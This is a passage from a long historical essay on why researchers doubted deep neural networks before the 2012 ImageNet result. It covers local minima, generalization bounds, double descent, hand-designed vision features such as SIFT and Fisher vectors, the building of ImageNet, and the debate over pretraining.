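LeCun's group had built both the network and the data set, so the result calls for some caution. The same talk reported much closer figures on the standard test of handwritten digits, with error rates of 1.4% for a support vector machine, 1.6% for an ordinary two-layer network and 0.8% for a convolutional network. Researchers who compared only support vector machines and ordinary networks on digits had no practical reason to accept the networks' lack of theoretical guarantees.

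Advocates of support vector machines also had theorems that their method can approximate any rule. LeCun replied that such theorems ignore how much computation the approximation takes. Parity, the odd-or-even problem from *Perceptrons*, shows how much this can depend on the number of layers. For 20 inputs, a tree of 19 XOR gates is enough, because each gate combines two values into one. A two-layer circuit with one unit for each input pattern that should give "odd" needs 524,288 such units. LeCun argued that recognizing objects also takes much less computation with many layers than with a few. He had experiments to support this but no proof for photographs.

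### Why training rarely gets stuck

The fear of local minima rested partly on experience, since networks with many layers, except convolutional ones, did train badly in the 1990s. In his lecture, Hinton traces much of this to starting weights that were typically too small. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by weights as it passes back through the layers. If each layer halves the signal, less than a thousandth of it is left after ten layers, and the early layers hardly learn. To someone watching the training, this looks just like being stuck in a local minimum, but better starting weights fix it.

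LeCun gave another answer in 2007. There are many local minima, he said, but a lot of them are equally good. If two hidden units in a layer swap places along with their connections, the network still computes the same function. A layer of 500 units can be arranged in more than 10^1,100 ways, so every good solution has that many equivalents. LeCun reported that training was unreliable in small networks, especially ones with just enough units for the task, and very consistent in large ones.

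Dauphin, Pascanu and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Identifying and Attacking the Saddle Point Problem in High-Dimensional Non-Convex Optimization* (2014). They argued that most points where the slope is zero are saddle points, where the error curves upward in some directions and downward in others, like the height of the ground at a mountain pass. The two-weight network has a saddle point at w₁ = w₂ = 0. From there, raising both weights lowers the error, while raising one and lowering the other increases it. At a local minimum, the error curves upward in every direction. If a coin toss decided whether each direction curved up or down, a point with zero slope would be a local minimum one time in four with two weights and almost never with millions.

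On a real error surface, the curvatures in different directions are not independent, so Dauphin and colleagues relied on results from physics about random surfaces. On those surfaces, flat places with a high error are almost all saddle points, and local minima have close to the lowest possible error. They found the same pattern in small networks trained on shrunken images, where flat places with higher error had a larger share of directions leading down.

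A saddle point slows training but does not stop it. If both weights in the two-weight network start at 0.01, the slope is small, and a first step of one tenth of the slope raises each weight by only 0.002. But this is growth of 20% per step, so both weights pass 0.5 after a little over twenty steps.

In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2015), Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, including LeCun, related a network's error to a physical model of magnetic materials. In this model, the local minima of a large system cluster in a narrow band just above the lowest error, and poor minima become exponentially rarer as the system grows. They also trained networks of several sizes on small images of digits, 1,000 times each from random starting points. The final error varied widely between runs for small networks but was nearly the same every time for large ones.

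The experiment is more convincing than the mathematics. The researchers could derive the physical model only by assuming, among other things, that whether a unit is active does not depend on the image, which is false of any useful network. They acknowledged the problem, and some of them posed removing such assumptions as an open problem that year. Safran and Shamir showed in 2018 that poor local minima are common in some small two-layer networks, and that adding a few extra units makes them much rarer.

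The doubters were right that poor local minima exist, and the danger of getting stuck in one was greater in the small networks of the 1990s than in later ones. They had no good reason to expect the danger to grow with network size, although that seemed natural. Vision researchers raised the question of local minima again when they saw the 2012 result, Jitendra Malik recalled, and within a year or two other groups had trained similar networks with similar success.

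### Why the bounds were true but uninformative

A generalization bound of the kind above has to hold for every possible source of data, including the most misleading one. Actual data may be much easier to learn from. Cohn and Tesauro (1990), in *Can Neural Networks Do Better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, trained networks on various simple functions and measured how the average error fell as they added examples. In some cases, doubling the examples halved the error, as the theory's worst case would suggest. In others, the error fell exponentially, so doubling the examples might cut it from 10% to 1%. So five years before the bets, there was published evidence that the bounds could be far too pessimistic, though only for simple functions.

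Zhang, Bengio and colleagues settled the matter for image classification in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017). They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories with 50,000 training images, and a convolutional network with about 1.6 million weights. They replaced every training label with one drawn at random, so one picture of a frog might be labeled "truck" and another "ship". The labels now had no connection to the pictures, so a network could get them right only by memorizing them.

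The network learned all 50,000 random labels, but it scored about 10% on new pictures, the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, without any technique to discourage memorizing, the same network also got every training picture right, and it scored about 86% on new ones. The researchers repeated the random-label experiment on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, and a larger network learned about 95% of the labels.

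This experiment shows why the bounds were a poor forecast of test error. The VC bound depends on the type of network, the number of examples and the training error, which were the same in both CIFAR-10 runs, so the bound was the same too. It had to be at least 90%, the test error with random labels. A bound that high was also correct for the run with true labels, but it wasn't useful, because the test error there was 14%.

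The doubters were also right that a network of this size can memorize its whole training set, but they were wrong to conclude that it would do nothing better when the labels followed a pattern. Learning theorists already had reasons not to judge a network by its number of weights alone. Support vector machines can use an enormous number of features, and their wide margin protects them from overfitting. In 1996 Peter Bartlett extended this thinking to neural networks in a paper whose title states the result, *For Valid Generalization, the Size of the Weights Is More Important than the Size of the Network*.

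### Double descent

Textbooks taught that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model gains parameters. A model with too few misses the pattern, one with too many fits the noise, and the best is somewhere in between. In *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-Off* (2019), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues trained models of increasing size, well past the point where a model can fit every training example. Test error first followed the textbook curve, peaked near that point, and then fell again. They named this pattern double descent, and in several of their experiments the largest models did best.

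One experiment trained networks with a single hidden layer on 4,000 handwritten digits. The network outputs ten numbers for each digit, one per category, so a perfect fit has to match 40,000 numbers. The test error peaked when the network had about 40,000 weights, or roughly 50 hidden units.

A line through two points shows why the peak occurs. Suppose the truth is y = x, and the measurements are 1.0 at x = 1 and 1.2 at x = 1.1, where the correct value is 1.1. A straight line has two parameters, just enough to pass through both points, and only one line does so. Its slope is 2, so at x = 3 it predicts 5 when the truth is 3, and a measurement error of 0.1 has become a prediction error of 2. A model with many more parameters than data points can fit the same points in countless ways, and common training methods tend to settle on a solution with small weights, which often varies more gently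 between and beyond the points.

Double descent removes the strongest reason for thinking that 60 million weights were bound to be too many. Overfitting is still a real problem, and the 2012 network needed extra, altered copies of its training images to limit it. Whether the error falls a second time also depends on the data and the training method, and it isn't guaranteed to fall below its first minimum.

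### What theory explains now

The theoretical understanding that Jackel bet on is still incomplete. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe the current understanding as "primitive" and write that people still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error. But they think a theory is emerging that gives up worst-case guarantees in exchange for accurate predictions of average behavior.

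Some of it concerns simplified networks that mathematicians can solve completely. If the units only add and multiply, as in the two-weight example, researchers can show that every local minimum is as good as the best solution, however many layers there are. But such a network can compute only weighted sums of pixels, which are far from enough to recognize cats.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that the wider a network's layers are, the less each weight has to move during training. In the limit of infinite width, and with suitable scaling, the network trains like a kernel method, the family that includes support vector machines. Its training problem then becomes convex, and theorists can prove that the training error goes to zero. This is the guarantee critics had asked for, but it applies to networks that behave like the kernel methods those critics preferred.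 A network in this limit hardly changes its features, and LeCun's comparison suggests that learned features were the main advantage of deep networks. The early proofs also required impractically large widths. One by Du, Zhai and colleagues needed a number of hidden units proportional to the sixth power of the number of examples, which for ImageNet is about 10^36.

Other results are more useful in practice. Simon and colleagues point to scaling laws, which are simple formulas that relate a network's error to its size and the amount of data. They also point to methods for finding good training settings on a small network and transferring them to a large one. Researchers first found the scaling laws as patterns in their measurements, much as Kepler described the orbits of the planets before Newton explained them.

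Andrew Gordon Wilson disagrees that classical theory has failed. In *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), he argues that long-established bounds can explain why huge networks succeed if they are based on how simple the trained solution is rather than on the number of weights. Some bounds of this type do guarantee an error rate below 100%. One of the first for ImageNet, which Zhou, Veitch and colleagues published in 2019, guaranteed that a compressed network would mislabel at most 96.5% of new photographs, when random guessing would mislabel 99.9%. Later bounds are much tighter. Wilson makes a good case that the size of these networks is no paradox, but researchers in 1995 could not have used his explanation to decide whether to build one, because it applies only after a network has been trained.

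### Was it reasonable to ask for a guarantee?

In 2017 the researcher Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to "alchemy" in a prize talk at NIPS, because people relied on tricks they could not explain. LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, replied that rejecting methods without a good theory had led the field to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked. He wrote that steam engines came before thermodynamics, and compared studying only methods with a good theory to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere.

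The comparison is fair to the critics of 2007 but less fair to those of 1995. On small data sets, researchers often had to choose between methods that performed about equally well, and it made sense to prefer the one that gave repeatable results and needed less expertise. Those who moved to support vector machines for such work gave up little, and they had no obligation to bet their careers on computers and data sets that did not exist yet.

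The skeptics wrongly treated the missing guarantee as evidence of failure. A bound above 100% gave no information about how well the network would do, so an error of 7.8% did not contradict it. LeCun said in Whistler that when theory and evidence disagree, the theory is wrong, but in this case they never disagreed.

The error rate on test images gave better information, with its own guarantee. If researchers are careful not to choose a network for its fit to the test images, they avoid the problem of picking one that did well by luck, and the number of weights does not matter. With 58,320 test images, elementary statistics puts the true error rate within 0.7 percentage points of the measured 7.8%, with 99% confidence. This guarantee applies equally to a support vector machine and to a network nobody understands, but only for new images from the same source. Neither method could give a critic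 the same assurance about photographs from elsewhere.

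## The case from computer vision: designed features worked better on the field's own tests

Vision researchers had a more practical objection to neural networks than learning theorists did. On the photographs the field used to compare programs, networks did worse than methods built around hand-designed features.

They also had a firm idea of how to do good vision research. As Hinton, who was in the opposing camp, described it in *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*, a researcher thinks about the nature of a visual task, preferably writes down some equations, works out the necessary computations, programs them and checks whether the program works. David Marr had urged much the same order of work in the 1970s. Researchers who trained a network to learn everything from examples skipped most of these steps.

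In a prologue added in 2017 to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton write that most vision researchers thought a network would "never" learn to classify objects in natural images just from pictures and names. Jitendra Malik, one of the doubters, wrote more mildly that year in Communications of the ACM that mainstream researchers did not think networks could compete with their hand-designed features. The field had plenty of results to base that view on.

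### From patches to a label

By 2010 the best image classifiers used hand-designed features in much the same way. They usually described each small patch of an image with SIFT, which divides the square patch into 16 cells and records how strongly brightness changes in each of eight directions within each cell, giving 128 numbers. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes a typical setup, in which the program discards color and computes descriptors at four sizes, every 4 to 10 pixels. A photograph of 200 by 200 pixels then yields nearly 4,000 overlapping patches.

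The next step needs a "visual vocabulary". A clustering program sorts patches from many training images into groups of similar patches, such as corners or bits of striped texture, and the center of each group becomes a visual word. The older method assigned each patch of a new image to the nearest word and counted how often each word occurred. Two photographs of bicycles tend to have similar counts even if the bicycles are in different parts of the image.

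Counting discards a lot of information, and the Fisher vector keeps more of it. Suppose a descriptor were a single number and the vocabulary had two words, centered at 0 and 10. One image has patches at 1, 1 and 9, and another has patches at −1, −1 and 11. Both images have a count of two for the first word and one for the second. A Fisher vector also adds up how far, and in which direction, the patches lie from their words. The totals are +2 and −1 for the first image and −2 and +1 for the second, so a classifier can tell them apart.

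Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues, in *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, give the full formula. For each visual word, the main entry is

(1 / (T√w)) × Σ γ(x − μ)/σ

The sum runs over the T patches of the image, and x is the descriptor of one patch. The word has center μ, spread σ and overall frequency w, and γ measures, from 0 to 1, how well the patch fits that word rather than the others. A similar sum measures whether the patches are more or less spread out than usual. Together, the entries show how the vocabulary would have to change to fit this image better.

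Neither method records where in the image a patch was. Sánchez and colleagues restore a little of the layout by computing four Fisher vectors, one for the whole image and one each for its top, middle and bottom thirds, since sky is usually at the top and grass at the bottom. With descriptors shortened to 64 numbers and a vocabulary of 256 words, each vector has 33,024 numbers, so the four together have 132,096.

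Finally, a linear support vector machine learns one weight per number in the image's description for each category, and it picks the category with the highest weighted sum. For 1,000 categories, that is 132 million weights, more than twice as many as in the network that won the ImageNet challenge in 2012. But training them is a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

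"Hand-designed" is a slightly misleading name, because the visual vocabulary and the classifier's weights were learned from data. People designed the descriptor and the rules for summarizing it. When the classifier confused cats with dogs, training did not change what SIFT measured, whereas backpropagation would have adjusted every layer of a neural network.

### What the pipeline achieved

The field's most respected test before ImageNet was PASCAL VOC, a yearly contest on photographs of 20 kinds of things, including cats, buses and potted plants. The winners in 2007 and 2008 extracted many types of features, counted visual words separately for each type, and combined the counts with a non-linear support vector machine. According to Sánchez and colleagues, the computing needed to train such a machine grows between the square and the cube of the number of images. Ten times as many photographs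 would take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, so the method was practical only because the data sets were small.

Fisher vectors removed this obstacle. They did well with a linear classifier, whose training time grows only in proportion to the number of images. On the 2007 PASCAL photographs, they reached a mean average precision of 61.7%. To calculate this score, researchers rank all the test images by the program's confidence that each contains, say, a cat. In the simplest version, if the only three cat pictures come first, second and fourth, the score for cats is the average of 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, or about 92%. The final score is the mean over all 20 categories. A score of 61.7% was far below human performance but well above what simple word counts achieved.

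The first ImageNet challenge took place in 2010 as what ImageNet (2010) calls a "taster competition" alongside PASCAL VOC. A team from the electronics company NEC and the University of Illinois won with a top-5 error of 28%. The organizers' simple baseline had an error of 80%, according to ImageNet's results slides. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the winners combined SIFT with a second hand-designed feature. Xerox's European research center came second with Fisher vectors. In 2011 the Xerox team won, according to ImageNet (2011), and its researchers brought the best published error on the 2010 test images down to 25.7%.

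So at the end of 2011, vision researchers had a method that worked on real photographs, ran on a million of them and was still improving, though slowly. Nobody had entered a deep network in either year.

### What would have convinced Malik

Malik recalls telling Hinton that the vision community would need to see results on the real-world data sets it used. Neural networks had done well on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the tiny pictures of CIFAR, but vision researchers regarded both as "toy datasets". Malik writes that Hinton took the advice seriously, and that he likes to think their conversation helped inspire the 2012 network.

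LeCun's results from his 2007 talk in Whistler would not have met this condition. His network had easily beaten a support vector machine that worked on raw pixels, but no vision researcher would have used one that way. The comparison left out the descriptors and visual words, the part of the method that the field believed in.

Malik's condition was fair but nearly impossible to meet. He says himself that neither PASCAL VOC nor Caltech101, the 102-category collection on which a crude brain model had once matched the best systems, had enough training data for large networks. In a podcast interview quoted in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, LeCun recalls that when researchers tried anyway, with only a few thousand training images, the network learned all of them perfectly but did much worse than the standard systems on new ones.

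LeCun admitted as much at the time. On slides for a 2008 workshop, LeCun, in *Panel on Shape Representation*, wrote that feature learning had so far not worked as well for objects as for handwriting. The slides, which also include those of his fellow panelist Jean Ponce, give these results on Caltech101:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network trained on labeled images | 20% |
| Convolutional network with filters learned from unlabeled images | 54% |
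| One layer of learned filters, with adjustments for contrast | 58% |
| Fixed filters like those of the crude brain model | 59% |
| Direct comparison of hand-designed descriptors | 73% |

The best single piece of evidence for the skeptics came from their leading opponent, four years before anyone knew which side would win. An ordinary convolutional network, the kind that later came to dominate the field, misclassified four out of five pictures, while untrained filters classified most of them correctly.

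The slides also show how much the results depended on know-how. With one layer of learned filters, LeCun's group got 16% right when it passed the filters' output through the S-shaped function then customary. When the group used the absolute value instead, which removes the minus signs, the score rose to 51%. A laboratory that gave up after trying the customary function would not have known that a one-line change could triple its result.

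This makes it easier to believe an anonymous vision researcher who told Cardon and colleagues that "nobody could get those machines to work". The researcher said that five laboratories in the world knew how, but the researcher's own did not. When LeCun visited as a guest professor, colleagues had to make an effort to have lunch with him. He would tell them that his ten-layer network did as well as their methods, and they would ask what was new about that. He also complained that there was not enough data. Outsiders could not easily distinguish a method that worked only for its inventors from one that did not work, so their doubts were understandable.

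### "People did not believe in data"

LeCun's complaint about data also met with a doubt that had little to do with neural networks. Fei-Fei Li began building ImageNet in 2007 as a new professor at Princeton. She thought programs failed largely because their training data covered too little of the world. The most popular data set at the time had only twenty kinds of objects. Li and Krishna call the focus on data "fairly contrarian", since most researchers were working on better algorithms.

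Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* draws on Li's memoir to describe how people reacted to the project. A few months in, a mentor told her that she had taken the idea "way too far" and that the trick was to grow with one's field, not leap far ahead of it. Others doubted that the algorithms of the day would benefit from so many images. Li and her student Jia Deng also calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to choose and label the pictures. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut this to about two years, with about 50,000 workers in 167 countries taking part. The project still nearly exhausted her laboratory's money.

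In 2009 the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the leading conference in the field, accepted the ImageNet paper as a poster, not a talk. Li turned the data set into a contest partly to attract attention. Eleven teams entered in 2010, and fewer in 2011. The winners in both years used support vector machines, and by her account each improved only slightly on earlier work. "If ImageNet was a bet," she writes, "it was time to start wondering if we'd lost."

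For two years, the people who doubted that a huge data set would help had a point, because it did little for the algorithms they knew. Neither they nor Li saw that the value of the data depended on the algorithm. Li was the leading advocate of data, but she was hardly thinking about neural networks. She recalls that most people in the field regarded a neural network as a "dusty artifact" in a glass case. The researchers who did advocate networks lacked data.

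The Xerox group, at least, took large collections of photographs seriously soon after ImageNet. *Improving the Fisher Kernel for Large-Scale Image Classification* (Perronnin, Sánchez and Mensink, 2010) reports that classifiers did surprisingly well when trained on hundreds of thousands of photographs from Flickr groups, whose members had not meant them as training data. Li's remark in a 2024 interview that "people did not believe in data" before ImageNet is therefore too sweeping if it means the whole field.

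### The paper that CVPR turned down

Hinton said in the lecture that CVPR rejected a paper by LeCun and his colleagues even though it beat the state of the art in semantic segmentation, which means labeling every pixel of an image with the kind of object it belongs to. One reviewer, he said, objected that it "tells us nothing about computer vision because everything's learned". The 2017 prologue gives the same reason for the rejection, that the paper used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

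Neither account names the paper. The most likely candidate is *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* (Farabet, Couprie and colleagues, 2012). LeCun co-wrote it, and the topic and date fit. Its system labels a small image in less than a second. If this is the paper, the reviewer's complaint was inaccurate, because the system also used ordinary vision engineering. Farabet and colleagues trained a convolutional network to compute the features, but they first divided the image into a tree of segments by comparing neighboring pixels.

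Someone who goes to a vision conference to learn how seeing works may reasonably want more than a good score, but the standard pipeline did not meet that demand very well either. People understood each component but had found the combination largely by trial and error. Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that their formula treats the patches of an image as independent, which is generally false, especially when the patches overlap. To get competitive results, they also had to take the square root of every entry in the Fisher vector, and researchers have since offered several explanations of why this helps. ImageNet (2012) describes the best designed-feature entry of that year as a weighted sum of four classifiers, each with its own type of feature.

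CVPR was also less closed to neural networks than the story suggests. LeCun had been a program chair there in 2006, according to a biography on VALSE, a forum for vision researchers, and the conference had published his group's work on convolutional networks in 2004. In 2012, the year it apparently turned down the segmentation paper, it accepted a paper from Hinton's group on Boltzmann machines, another type of neural network (listed in ML Anthology). It also published *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, by Dan Cireşan, Ueli Meier and Jürgen Schmidhuber.

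In June 2012, four months before the ImageNet result, CVPR held a full-day tutorial on deep learning. Its announcement, *Deep Learning Methods for Vision* (Fergus, Lee and colleagues, 2012), says that SIFT and similar features capture only low-level information about edges, and that people have found it difficult to design features for anything higher, such as the parts of objects. Kai Yu, one of the teachers, had been on the team that won the first ImageNet challenge with designed features.

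So there was no ban, but neural network papers may well have been held to a higher standard, and Hinton tells other stories that suggest this. A friend on the program committee of NIPS, the machine learning conference, told him that the committee had rejected his paper because it had already accepted one on deep learning. In about 2009, a reviewer for another machine learning conference, ICML, told Yoshua Bengio that neural network papers had no place there. Malik remembers an inside joke that having the words "neural networks" in a title predicted rejection at NIPS.

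### A fair verdict, or one that the field brought about itself?

This leaves two ways to read the years before 2012. Either vision researchers judged neural networks fairly on poor results, or their reviewing and funding decisions kept better results from appearing.

Most of the testimony for the second reading dates from after deep learning's victory, and much of it comes from the winners. Both accounts of the segmentation paper come from Hinton, and neither includes the reviews. He says he is unsure of the year of the ICML review. The anonymous researcher who spoke of five laboratories also described the 2012 workshop, and gave the error rates of the best entries other than Hinton's as 27.03%, 27.18% and 27.68%. The official figure for the best of them is 26.17%. The error is harmless, but it shows that a precise memory can be wrong. Malik's account carries more weight, because he has nothing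 to gain from having been a skeptic. LeCun's slides carry the most, because he wrote them in 2008, before the victory.

Not all deep learning researchers agree that the field ignored them. Schmidhuber's *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* disputes the claim that convolutional networks were "forsaken" before 2012 and points to contests that these networks won in 2011. But those contests did not use the vision field's main data sets, so they would not have satisfied Malik.

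The ImageNet challenge weakens the case for blaming the reviewers. Teams could enter without anyone's approval, and the organizers simply counted the mistakes in the labels they submitted. The labeled photographs were available from 2010, yet the proponents of deep learning entered nothing for two years. They didn't need a large equipment grant either. The network that won in 2012 trained for five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. The manufacturer, Nvidia, had refused Hinton's request for a free card a few years earlier, but any university laboratory could afford such cards. Hinton says that when the result came, the leaders of the field admitted they had been wrong and switched within a year, which people determined to suppress a method don't usually do.

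The damage was probably greater among students. In a podcast interview quoted by Deep Dojo, Bengio said that in the late 1990s and early 2000s he had to twist his students' arms to get them to work on neural networks, because they were afraid that conferences would reject their papers, as often happened. Training these networks depended on know-how, so a shortage of students mattered a great deal. If only five laboratories could do it, that was partly because few people had spent years learning how, and few had done so partly because it looked like a bad career move. The field's low opinion of neural networks therefore contributed to some of the poor results on which that opinion was based.

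The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) partly offset this by paying for the small group around Hinton, LeCun and Bengio to meet and keep working on an unpopular idea, as it did with the rebel workshop of 2007. The group would not have needed this support if the field had been open to neural networks. Bengio credits the institute with promoting the new wave of deep learning. Cardon and colleagues call its support in the lean years "exclusive", but that can hardly be right, since all three researchers had university posts and the same article describes the help that neural network researchers got from industry.

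After ImageNet was released in 2009, skepticism can have delayed progress by no more than about three years, until the contest of 2012. Before the release, accepting more neural network papers at conferences would not have supplied a million labeled photographs. Even if more people had believed LeCun when he said that his networks were short of data, a much earlier ImageNet seems unlikely, because Mechanical Turk opened only in 2005 and labeling millions of pictures by other means would have taken Li's students 18 years. A smaller collection of a few hundred thousand photographs might have been possible, but nobody with the money to build it had a reason to think it would help.

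## The case made by deep learning's proponents, and what they got wrong

While most vision researchers were refining their descriptors, Bengio and LeCun (2007) argued in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* that this could not work in the long run. They compared methods by how much computing, training data and human labor they required. Hand-designed features need less computing and fewer examples but more labor. Someone who understands edges and lighting can get decent results from a few thousand pictures, but that knowledge doesn't help with speech or email, so each new task requires more design work. Extra data also helps less, because training cannot change what the features measure. A network that learns its own features needs far more examples and computing, but both were getting cheaper every year.

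The chapter is combative, calling the design of features for each task "defeatism", faith in all-purpose support vector machines "denial", and its own strategy "optimism". But Bengio and LeCun accepted that any learning method has to build in assumptions, since the "no free lunch" theorem shows that every method does badly on some kinds of data. They wanted a few broad assumptions, such as the one behind convolution, that a pattern can turn up anywhere in an image.

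Deep learning's proponents asked whether researchers would need a specialized program for each of several thousand kinds of objects. This complaint was already out of date when the ImageNet challenge began in 2010, because the same hand-designed features served all 1,000 of its categories.

### The argument for many layers

They also argued for depth. A support vector machine that compares whole images works much like a set of templates, and templates work poorly when shapes vary. A capital U shares more pixels with an O in the same place than with another U shifted a few pixels to the side. If a letter can vary in six independent ways, such as position, size and slant, and each takes ten steps to cover, one letter needs a million templates.

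Layers can handle variation in stages. Suppose a 5-by-5-pixel mark can appear anywhere in a white 1,000-by-1,000-pixel image. A template matcher needs nearly a million templates, one per position. A convolutional network needs only one filter with 25 weights, applied at every position, and a unit that detects whether the filter matched anywhere.

Bengio and LeCun use parity, the odd-or-even problem, as a mathematical example. The figure given earlier, 524,288 units for 20 inputs in two layers, applies to circuits of AND and OR gates. They acknowledge that threshold units, the kind in early neural networks, need far fewer. For four inputs, a network can use four hidden units that each add up the inputs and give 1 when the total is at least 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively. The output unit adds the first, subtracts the second, adds the third and subtracts the fourth.

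| Inputs equal to 1 | Hidden units | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

This is the XOR network from the discussion of *Perceptrons*, extended to more inputs. For 20 inputs it needs 20 hidden units. The table shows that output weights of plus and minus one are enough, contrary to the chapter's objection that the weights must double at each step and so become enormous.

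Depth still reduces the number of connections. For 20 inputs, a tree of 19 XOR gates, each made of three threshold units, has 114 connections, while the shallow network has 420. For 1,000 inputs, the figures are about 6,000 and a million. This reduction is large, but nowhere near the exponential one that made parity such an impressive example.

The depth argument was therefore strong against one rival and weaker against others. The chapter proves that a support vector machine with the most popular similarity measure needs exponentially many terms to compute parity. It does not prove that a neural network needs more than one hidden layer, and the vision field's pipeline did not compare whole images. Matus Telgarsky and others later proved that some functions need exponentially more units in a shallow network than in a deep one, but those proofs don't concern photographs either. The best evidence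 about photographs is experimental. The 2012 paper *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that removing any one of its network's middle layers lowered accuracy on the first guess by about two percentage points.

### What an outsider could have known by September 2012

Neural networks had been used commercially in vision for more than a decade. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 7,291 handwritten digits from zip codes, and it misclassified 5% of new ones. In 1998 they reported that a system built around such networks was reading several million bank checks a day.

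Speech recognition came next. In 2009 Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Geoffrey Hinton used a deep network to identify the basic sounds in recorded sentences, and did slightly better than the best earlier systems. Two years later Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft used deep networks to transcribe telephone conversations, and the share of words their system got wrong fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. Speech researchers had worked on that test for years, and cutting errors by a third was a far bigger improvement than usual.

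In 2011, Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland won image contests with convolutional networks trained on graphics cards. In August they won a contest to recognize 43 types of German traffic sign with an error rate of 0.54%. On the same pictures, the error rate was 1.16% for people and 3.86% for the best entry without a neural network. The group also won a contest in reading handwritten Chinese characters.

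The speech results should have been the most convincing to an outsider. They came on a test that speech researchers respected, and both the inventors and a company laboratory obtained them, which showed that more than a few devotees could get the method to work. Photographs were a harder case because the objects in them are not neatly cropped like digits and traffic signs. An ordinary convolutional network had also done very badly on the Caltech101 image dataset.

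But in these results, networks did well where labeled examples were plentiful and badly where they were scarce. Caltech101 had only about 30 per category, while ImageNet had over a thousand. Someone who noticed this pattern could reasonably have expected a deep network to be competitive on ImageNet within a few years. Nothing published by then would have justified predicting that it would win by more than ten percentage points at the first attempt.

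### Early hopes and the detour through pretraining

Advocates who expected quick success from backpropagation in the 1980s had the right method but badly underestimated the data and computing it needed. The prologue to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* admits that backpropagation "did not live up to the very high expectations of its advocates" in that decade. Networks with many layers, which should have given the most impressive results, were the hardest to train. LeCun's 1989 digit network had just under 10,000 weights. The paper's 2012 network had about 6,000 times as many and was trained on about 165 times as many images.

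Proponents were also wrong for several years about how to train deep networks. In 2006 Hinton's group proposed unsupervised pretraining, which means training on images without labels before training on labeled ones. The first layer learns to represent the images well enough to reproduce them, and each later layer does the same with the output of the layer below it. Backpropagation then adjusts the whole network to the labels, starting from weights near useful features instead of from random values. Bengio and LeCun presented this as the solution to poor local minima, and many people in the small deep learning community came to consider it essential.

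LeCun doubted that deep networks needed pretraining. In slides from August 2006, he wrote that backpropagation alone could train them "reasonably well", especially if they had some structure, such as convolution (LeCun, 2006). Later results supported this view. In 2010 Cireşan and colleagues trained a plain network with five hidden layers by ordinary backpropagation, using a graphics card and distorted copies of the training digits, and got an error of 0.35% on the standard digit test. In 2011 Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio found that pretraining brought no benefit when labels were plentiful and the units simply turned negative sums into zero. The 2012 network used such units. In its builders' test on small pictures, these units learned six times as fast as the usual S-shaped kind.

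Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton left out pretraining "to simplify our experiments", though they wrote that they expected it to help. Their network settled the argument without the technique that deep learning's proponents had thought necessary. Pretraining had worked on small data sets such as Caltech101, but the usual explanation for its success was largely mistaken. The belief that it was necessary directed the proponents' attention to learning without labels just when ImageNet made more than a million labeled images available. This may have delayed them, and might help explain why they didn't enter the ImageNet competition in 2010 or 2011.

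Learning without labels later returned in language models, the networks behind chatbots, which first learn to predict the next word in huge amounts of unlabeled text and are then trained for particular uses. The proponents were right that learning without labels would matter a great deal, but wrong to think that image classification depended on it.

### Data, computing and "The Bitter Lesson"

Others had argued more generally that more data helps more than a cleverer method. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft trained four methods to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text already contains the right answers, so they could increase the training text from a million words to a billion. All four methods were still improving at a billion words, and the extra text mattered more than the choice of method. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness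 of Data* (2009), Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google concluded more generally that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less.

Neither paper argued for neural networks. The Google researchers favored simple methods such as large tables of phrase counts. A reader they convinced might well have predicted that a linear classifier would win the ImageNet challenge, which would have been right in 2010 and 2011 but wrong in 2012.

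*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known version of the claim, arguing from the history of AI that general methods win because computing keeps getting cheaper. In the account of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed, so they build what they know about the task into their programs. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and eventually someone overtakes them with search or learning on a much larger scale. His examples are chess, where deep search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Go, speech recognition and vision. Vision researchers once looked for edges or used SIFT features, he writes, and "today all this is discarded".

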